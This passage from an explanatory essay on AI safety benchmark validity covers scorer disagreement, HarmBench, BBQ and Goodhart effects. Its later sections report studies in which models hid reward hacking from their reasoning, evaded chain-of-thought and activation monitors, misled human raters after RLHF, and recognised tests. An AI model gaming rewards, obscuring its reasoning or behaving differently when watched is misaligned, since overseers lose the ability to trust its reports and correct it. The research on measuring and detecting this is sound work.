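The scoring method strongly influenced the scores, as in the invented table. A benchmark's scores for gender bias and racial bias agreed more closely with each other than either did with another benchmark's score for the same kind of bias. Among reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, sharing a scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as measuring the same quality (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When Desai and colleagues distinguished only between AI judges and all other formats, the effect of measuring the same quality disappeared.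 But if most of the benchmarks with AI judges test refusal, the analysis can't fully separate the effect of the format from that of the quality.

#### A bias benchmark that may test reasoning

Desai and colleagues also examined BBQ, which is often the only bias benchmark that companies report for a new model. In one question, the model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym and asked who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype, or it may have reasoned badly.

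BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). This supports the suspicion that BBQ partly measures reasoning. It is weaker evidence that BBQ is a bad bias benchmark, because the other bias benchmarks barely correlate with each other. Cronbach and Meehl warned that when two tests that should correlate do not, the correlation alone can't show whether the fault lies in one of the tests or in the concept.

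In the earlier results from Ren and colleagues, scores on BBQ questions that give enough information for a definite answer had a correlation of 0.77 with ability, while scores on the ambiguous questions had a correlation of −0.37. Reporting the two kinds separately would therefore make it easier to see which of them produces the link with reasoning.

In another benchmark, DecodingTrust-Fair, a model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, given details such as education, race and sex. The model scores lower if its predictions differ between groups. A model with more knowledge of real income inequality may therefore score worse, which could explain why the benchmark correlated negatively with tests of knowledge.

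### Does HarmBench measure one tendency to refuse?

If a benchmark measures one quality, that quality should explain the pattern of answers within it as well as its agreement with other benchmarks. In October 2026, Stewart and colleagues tested this on HELM Safety, a leaderboard that combines five sets of prompts. Four of these plausibly measure whether models refuse harmful requests, but on three of them nearly every model passed nearly every item. The fourth, HarmBench, had an average pass rate of 67% and still separated the models.

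The data covered 81 models and 398 requests, and a model passed a request only if two AI judges both gave its response full marks. Stewart and colleagues used item response theory, a standard method for analysing exams. In its basic form, the probability that a model passes a request is

σ(a × (θ − b))

where θ is the model's tendency to refuse, b is the difficulty of the request, a is how sharply the request separates models, and σ turns the result into a probability. If there is only one tendency, a single θ for each model should predict its results as well as several would.

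HarmBench contains 199 direct requests, 99 that come with a longer scenario, and 100 that ask for copyrighted text. Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the results, fitted their formulas to the rest and predicted the hidden ones. The best formula with one tendency typically gave the actual result a probability of about 72%. With a separate tendency for each of the three kinds of request, this rose to 77%. The gain is modest, but it appeared in all five random splits of the data.

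Copyright accounts for much of it. The tendencies for direct requests and for requests with a scenario correlated at 0.79, while the tendency for copyright requests correlated with them at only 0.45 and 0.60. Stewart and colleagues suggest that results on copyright depend mostly on what a model memorised in training, which has little to do with whether it declines dangerous requests. When they removed the copyright items, using two tendencies instead of one raised the typical probability only from about 75% to 76%. A HarmBench score without the copyright items would therefore come much closer to measuring one thing.

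The mixture can distort comparisons between companies. When Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on their overall tendency to refuse, their pass rates still differed on 13 requests. When the models were matched separately on each kind of request, only one difference remained. Part of the drop may come from the method, because the separate scores use the same requests that are being tested and can absorb real differences between the companies. The study also included only 21 OpenAI and 11 Anthropic models.

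### The same answers under five scorers

A safety benchmark consists of prompts and a scorer, and either could cause a disagreement with another benchmark. To separate them, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, took five benchmarks that all draw their categories of harm from AI companies' usage policies. Thirteen open models answered every prompt once, and each benchmark's scorer then graded the answers to all five sets of prompts. These are the approximate results for the prompts from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions:

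| Scorer | What it looks for | Answers scored unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Any degree of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | A specific and convincing answer | 45% |
| HarmEval | An ethical concern | 35% |
| HEx-PHI | Substantial help that breaks a policy | 29% |
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | 12% |

The answers were the same each time, so an "unsafe rate" means little unless we know who scored it and how. Across the experiment, changing the scorer moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did (median standard deviation of 0.155 against 0.099). But this held for only eight of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive.

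Differences in strictness would do little harm if every scorer ranked the models in the same order. The scorers agreed about the extremes. Gemma 2 was always among the three safest models, and two of the three abliterated models were always among the four least safe. But one model adapted for finance moved across nine places depending on the prompts and scorer, and most of the instability was among models in the middle, which buyers are most likely to be comparing.

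Khan and Hadfield-Menell then applied Campbell and Fiske's test to ten categories of harm. Each should agree with the same category in other benchmarks more than with other categories in its own benchmark. These are six of the results:

| Category | Same category, other benchmarks | Other categories, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 |
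| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

Four of the ten categories passed, but three of them passed by less than 0.01, a margin far too small to be meaningful with 13 models. Fraud had the best result, but its score agrees almost as well with scores for other harms, so it probably reflects a general willingness to comply rather than anything particular to fraud. The abliterated models would strengthen this pattern, since they comply with almost everything.

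The figures for privacy are close to those in the invented table. Khan and Hadfield-Menell read the prompts that caused the most disagreement and found many borderline cases, such as questions about how surveillance cameras can reveal private information. One scorer may penalise any substantive explanation, while another penalises only instructions that someone could follow. The researchers also matched the categories by name, so the benchmarks may cover different things under "privacy".

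### Perhaps abler models really are safer

A safety benchmark can be valid even if its scores have a correlation of 0.8 with ability. A model has to know that a popular belief is false before it can avoid repeating it, so a more knowledgeable model may really be more truthful. Similarly, Cronbach and Meehl expected children's intelligence test scores to rise with age, but they would have been suspicious of a test item that correlated 0.95 with age.

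Ren and colleagues partly accept this. They argue that if a valid safety measure rises with ability, the problem will probably shrink as models improve, and safety researchers should work on something else. They also warn that being better in one respect does not make a model safer overall. The more capable models in their study were more truthful but also had more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

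An outside criterion would help to settle whether a benchmark adds anything. Suppose that a regulator has the safety records of many models in real use. Ability correlates 0.60 with a good record, and the benchmark correlates 0.80 with ability. If the benchmark measured only ability and noise, its correlation with a good record should be about 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48. If it is actually 0.60, the correlation that remains after allowing for ability is

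(0.60 − 0.48) / (√(1 − 0.80²) × √(1 − 0.60²)) = 0.12 / 0.48 = 0.25

The benchmark would then contain some information about safety that a test of ability does not. None of the four studies that compared models' scores had records like these. Such records would be especially valuable if models behave differently when they recognise a test. An easier option is to compare versions of one model before and after safety training. If its ability stays the same and its safety score rises, general ability can't explain the rise.

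### A few dozen related models

All these correlations treat each model as a separate subject, as psychologists treat people, but there are far fewer models and many are closely related. If we treat the 26 models as independent, a correlation of 0.82 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.6 to 0.9, so the result for ETHICS is fairly secure. For the human-written jailbreaks, the interval around −0.31 runs from about −0.6 to 0.1, so there may be no relationship. The true intervals are wider because models from one family share training methods and data, so ten versions of Llama provide much less evidence than ten unrelated models.

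Desai and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole model families when calculating confidence intervals. They also repeated the analysis separately for models released before and after October 2024 and reached similar conclusions.

The range of models matters too. Those in Ren and colleagues' study ran from a tiny version of Qwen to some of the best open models of early 2024, and such a wide range makes correlations with ability larger. If r is the correlation in the full group and u is the spread of ability in a narrower group divided by the spread in the full one, a standard formula gives the correlation to expect in the narrower group:

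r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

With r = 0.82 and a quarter of the original spread (u = 0.25), the correlation falls to about 0.34. A benchmark could therefore track ability closely across all models but only weakly among the few that a buyer is considering. The correlation between two good safety benchmarks would shrink in the same way, so a low correlation among similar models is weak evidence that the benchmarks measure different things. This problem will be common because many benchmarks no longer separate the best models. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis in which 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks had reached high or very high saturation.

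### Trustworthiness as several qualities

Some useful scores combine things that need not correlate. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns by adding up ratings of five signs, including heart rate and breathing. A weak correlation between two of the signs would not be a reason to reject the score, because it summarizes the baby's condition rather than measuring one hidden quality. An overall trustworthiness score may be of this kind, especially if it averages dimensions as different as privacy and truthfulness.

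Low correlations between the parts are then not a problem, but the choice of parts and their weights can change how models rank. Suppose one model refuses every request and another refuses none. The first gets 100 for refusing harmful requests and 0 for answering harmless ones, and the second gets the reverse. With equal weights, both score 50. If refusing harmful requests counts for 80% of the total, they score 80 and 20, and if it counts for 20%, they score 20 and 80. Data about the models can't determine the right weights, because a service for children and a university chemistry department need different trade-offs between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

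Reporting the components separately is therefore more useful than combining them. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend this for capability, behavioural robustness and a company's governance disclosures, and Stewart and colleagues recommend it for different kinds of refusal.

Even if trustworthiness as a whole has no single score, the benchmarks for each part of it still have to measure what they are named for, so a correlation of 0.29 between benchmarks for privacy is a problem. The scoring may be careless, or "privacy" may cover several qualities. The developers whom Li and colleagues interviewed were similarly divided about disagreement between human raters, which some saw as an error to remove and others as a sign that people's ideas of safety differ. Testing something narrower could help separate the two explanations, such as whether a model will help a stranger find a private person's home address.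 If several benchmarks agreed about that, the low correlation would be mainly due to the breadth of the category. If they still disagreed, the scorers would be the next thing to check.

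## Does a proxy still work once models are trained or selected on it?

A benchmark can stop measuring what it is named for once developers use it to improve their models. Suppose an AI judge accepts every answer that contains an invented citation and grades 90% of other answers correctly. If one answer in 1,000 contains an invented citation, and all of those answers are wrong, the judge is still right about 89.9% of the time. A check of 200 answers would probably miss the flaw. If a developer then trains a model to get high grades from this judge, invented citations will become more common because they always earn them. If half of the model's answers end up with one, the same judge will be right only 45% of the time.

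According to Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable when people make it a target. This can happen to a proxy even if no model is trained on it, when developers use its scores to choose among finished models. A proxy can also fail because a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently.

### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

A model in training can sometimes earn its reward through a shortcut, such as writing a program that passes the tests without solving the problem. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026), Google described a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. It was a small run and not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*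 (2026):

- Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent.
- Features of the solutions that tend to go with shortcuts became 26% more frequent.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A benchmark that searched the reasoning for talk of shortcuts would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had probably grown. To see by how much, suppose that the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and that the number rose by the same 26% as the features:

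| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

On these figures, unmentioned shortcuts quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only 10%. The model may have kept mentioning most of its shortcuts but in fewer or milder words, which would explain why use of the terms fell so much further. A benchmark that counted solutions with any mention of a shortcut would then have shown a 10% improvement instead of 61%, which is still in the wrong direction.

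In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention shortcuts less. It doesn't show that the penalty also caused the model to take more shortcuts, which might have happened anyway.

Even at the end, the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts in its reasoning, so a reader could still have caught many of them. But the number caught would have been a poor measure of whether the model was improving.

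### The same score with and without much cheating

According to *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026), OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that penalising a model for suspicious reasoning can remove the visible evidence of a behaviour faster than it removes the behaviour itself.

Zhou and Tao ran a similar experiment with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. They rewarded it for writing programs that passed one visible test, and used hidden tests to check whether the programs worked. The model could cheat by hard-coding the visible test's expected answer. Because this takes little thought, two of their monitors measured how early in its reasoning the model settled on its final answer. Before training, these monitors distinguished cheating from honest solutions moderately well, with AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.73.

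Zhou and Tao then penalised the model whenever a monitor's score was high, in three training runs for each monitor. At the end, the median score was zero in all six runs, but the hidden tests showed that the model was cheating on 9%, 13% and 16% of its outputs in three of the runs, and on 88%, 93% and 94% in the others. In the three runs with the most cheating, the model had learned to open with generic planning text, which delayed the signs of cheating that the monitors looked for.

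The penalty may have reduced cheating, since a run without a monitor ended with 98% cheating. But a developer who saw only the scores could not have told the better runs from the worse ones. For each monitor, the runs differed only in their random starting point.

A third monitor, which read the model's internal activity, had done slightly better before training (0.775). Its scores were also close to zero during training, even though the model cheated on at least 95% of its outputs in every run. The model did not have to learn to evade this monitor, because the training software read the internal activity at a different point in the text from where the researchers had validated it. A proxy that works in one place may therefore fail in another even before any optimisation.

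### Training on human approval

People's approval is also a proxy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and developers train the first model to get high ratings from the second. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes answers better or only more convincing.

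They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. For the questions, they used two reward models, one that imitated ratings of similar answers and one based on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, the reward was for passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people usually checked programs with a few simple tests. People then judged outputs from before and after training, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program:

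| Task and reward | Increase in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for being correct, correctness improved and wrong outputs misled people far less often.

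The programming reward's correlation with people's verdicts was 0.59, close to the correlation between two people's verdicts (0.63). Actual correctness had a weaker correlation with people's verdicts (0.49), so training on the reward could easily increase approval without making the programs work. The trained model also wrote programs that were harder to read, so people relied more on their own tests, and its wrong programs could pass all of those tests.

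#### A dispute about the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that serious bugs may explain much of the result. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the code cut them to fewer than 500 during training, so the model usually couldn't have found the answer. The reward models didn't see the passages at all. When they fixed these problems and used a newer model, training on general preferences made the answers more accurate. They repeated only one of the three set-ups, without the human judges. They also found shortened texts in the programming task, but thought the shortening was less likely to explain most of the effect there.

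The original study's lead author replied that such cuts are common in practice, and that hiding the passages from the reward model imitated people who don't have time to check them. The criticism still greatly weakens the study as evidence about ordinary training, where a competent developer would give the reward model the passages.

The reward model's lack of access to the passage matters less for a benchmark that scores how plausible an explanation looks. Without the passage, a reward model can score little except how convincing the argument sounds, and a plausibility benchmark with no answer key has much the same limitation. The study is therefore a reasonable warning about training on that kind of proxy.

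### Choosing the top scorer

Choosing the highest-scoring model also favours models that the proxy overrates, even if no model was trained on it. Suppose that across many models, real trustworthiness averages 70 points, with a standard deviation of 3, and the proxy adds an error that averages zero, with a standard deviation of 4. If the error is unrelated to real trustworthiness, the scores have a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5, and their correlation with real trustworthiness is 3/5, or 0.6.

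The error accounts for 16/25 of the variance in the scores. If everything follows a bell curve, it also accounts for 64% of the winner's lead over the average model:

| Models compared | Winner's average score | Real trustworthiness | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 77.7 | 72.8 | +4.9 |
| 100 | 82.5 | 74.5 | +8.0 |
| 1,000 | 86.2 | 75.8 | +10.4 |

Error adds nothing to the average model's score, but it adds 8 points to the score of the winner among 100. The winner scores 12.5 points above average on the proxy but is really only 4.5 points above average. Choosing by the proxy is therefore still better than choosing at random, though the best of the 100 models would typically be 7.5 points above average.

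Selection can do much worse if a few models' scores have very large errors. Suppose that one of the 100 models gained 30 points because it saw the test questions during training. It would almost certainly win, but its real trustworthiness would probably be only about 70, so the buyer would end up with an average model.

Retesting the winner on new questions helps if the error came from luck with the first set, in which case its score should fall to about 74.5. But if the error comes from a lasting trait, such as skill at quizzes, the winner will do just as well the second time. Developers can also build up such errors by testing many versions of a model, keeping the one with the best score and starting the next round from it. This has much the same effect as training on the proxy.

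### When a model recognises the test

A test score is meant to predict how a model behaves in real use, so it can mislead if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. For example, a model that misbehaves in 5% of real conversations, but recognises 80% of test conversations and behaves perfectly in those, will misbehave in only 1% of test conversations (5% × 0.2). An older model that misbehaves in 3% of real conversations but recognises only 40% of tests will misbehave in 1.8% of them (3% × 0.6), so the worse model would get the better score.

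In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether it probably came from a benchmark. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older models, and Claude Opus 4.6 did best.

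Some of this may reflect writing style. Every judging model found conversations with replies by Claude Opus 4.5 more like real use than conversations with replies by other models. The models were also asked directly about testing, so the results show what they can recognise when prompted, but not how often they think about testing unprompted or whether they act differently as a result.

Models sometimes mention in their reasoning that they may be in a test, but the rate varies widely. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found such remarks extremely rare in its tests, and *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) reports that a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 seldom said it believed it was in a safety evaluation. But Anthropic reported that such remarks by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. A low rate is weak evidence that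 a model hasn't noticed a test, because it can notice without saying so. Training a model not to make these remarks would repeat Google's accident, since the remarks could disappear while the model kept the ability to notice tests.

The evidence on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which altering models' awareness of being tested changed their safety-related behaviour, though the size and direction of the effect depended on the model. Other researchers added or removed remarks about testing in open-weight models' reasoning and found at most small effects on the answers. These results are compatible if the remarks are mostly a symptom of recognising the test. Another study cited in the paper suggests that knowledge about tests, learned in training, may make a model behave more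 safely even when it never mentions being tested.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities. A high score on EvalDetectBench is therefore a reason to check a model's safety scores, but not proof that they are wrong. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

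Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues point out that a model might instead behave worse when it recognizes a simulation, if it decides that its actions there have no real consequences.

### How well do the remedies work?

#### Keeping the proxy out of training

Google's policy is not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, and its comparison run suggests that this helps. But the other run accidentally applied its penalty to the reasoning, so a developer also needs to check what the training software has access to.

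Training can make a model's reasoning less informative even if nobody scores that reasoning. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) trained models on three tasks with flawed rewards, and a monitor flagged only 18% of the outputs that exploited the flaws. Penalising only the final answer can also affect the reasoning, because the answer depends on it. Reasoning that looks safe may make a safe-looking answer more likely, and training then reinforces both. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* calls this feedback spillover.

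Developers who leave a proxy out of training also lose a signal that might have improved the model. In three of Zhou and Tao's six runs with the early-answer monitors, the model cheated much less than in the run without a monitor. The penalty might be worth using if another test could identify those three runs.

#### Private test items

Keeping test questions private stops a model from memorising the answers, so it would prevent the 30-point error in the selection example. But it does little against a trick that works on any question. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, people wrote their own tests, which the model had never seen, and wrong programs still passed.

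Private questions can also look like test questions. Using real conversations should help, but Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found that the original model's style still had an influence after they replaced up to the last nine messages with a new model's writing. And keeping questions private does not prevent the selection effect if a developer can submit 100 versions of a model and see every score.

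#### Several proxies with different weaknesses

Averaging two proxies helps if their errors are unrelated. In the example with 100 models, adding a second proxy of the same quality would raise the winner's real trustworthiness from 74.5 to about 75.5 and reduce the error in the winner's score from 8.0 points to 4.9. If the two proxies' errors had a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because both gave higher scores to fluent explanations, the error in the winner's score would fall only to 7.5. Adding a second AI judge therefore offers little extra protection if the same arguments sway both judges.

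Keeping one proxy out of both training and selection is often more useful. In Google's run, the words in the reasoning suggested improvement, while the features of the solutions suggested the opposite. A disagreement like this doesn't show which measure is right, but it gives developers a reason to inspect the outputs themselves.

#### Validating again after each new model

Zhou and Tao's monitors passed their checks before training, so developers need to check a proxy again on the trained model's outputs. Rechecking doesn't always take many labels. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in unmentioned shortcuts as large as Google's, a developer would need about 45 confirmed shortcuts from each version of the model. Finding them could take far more work if the model rarely takes shortcuts.

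New tests are also worth running on older models. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has unusually strong control over what it writes in its reasoning, but nobody knew this when Google released it because the benchmark that measures it did not exist yet.

The new labels must come from a source that the trained model can't mislead in the same way. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, people's error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7% after the model was trained, although they spent slightly longer on each program and wrote slightly more tests. If a developer had used their verdicts to revalidate the reward, the wrong programs that fooled them would have counted in its favour. The full set of tests, which averaged 34 per problem, would have exposed many of those programs.
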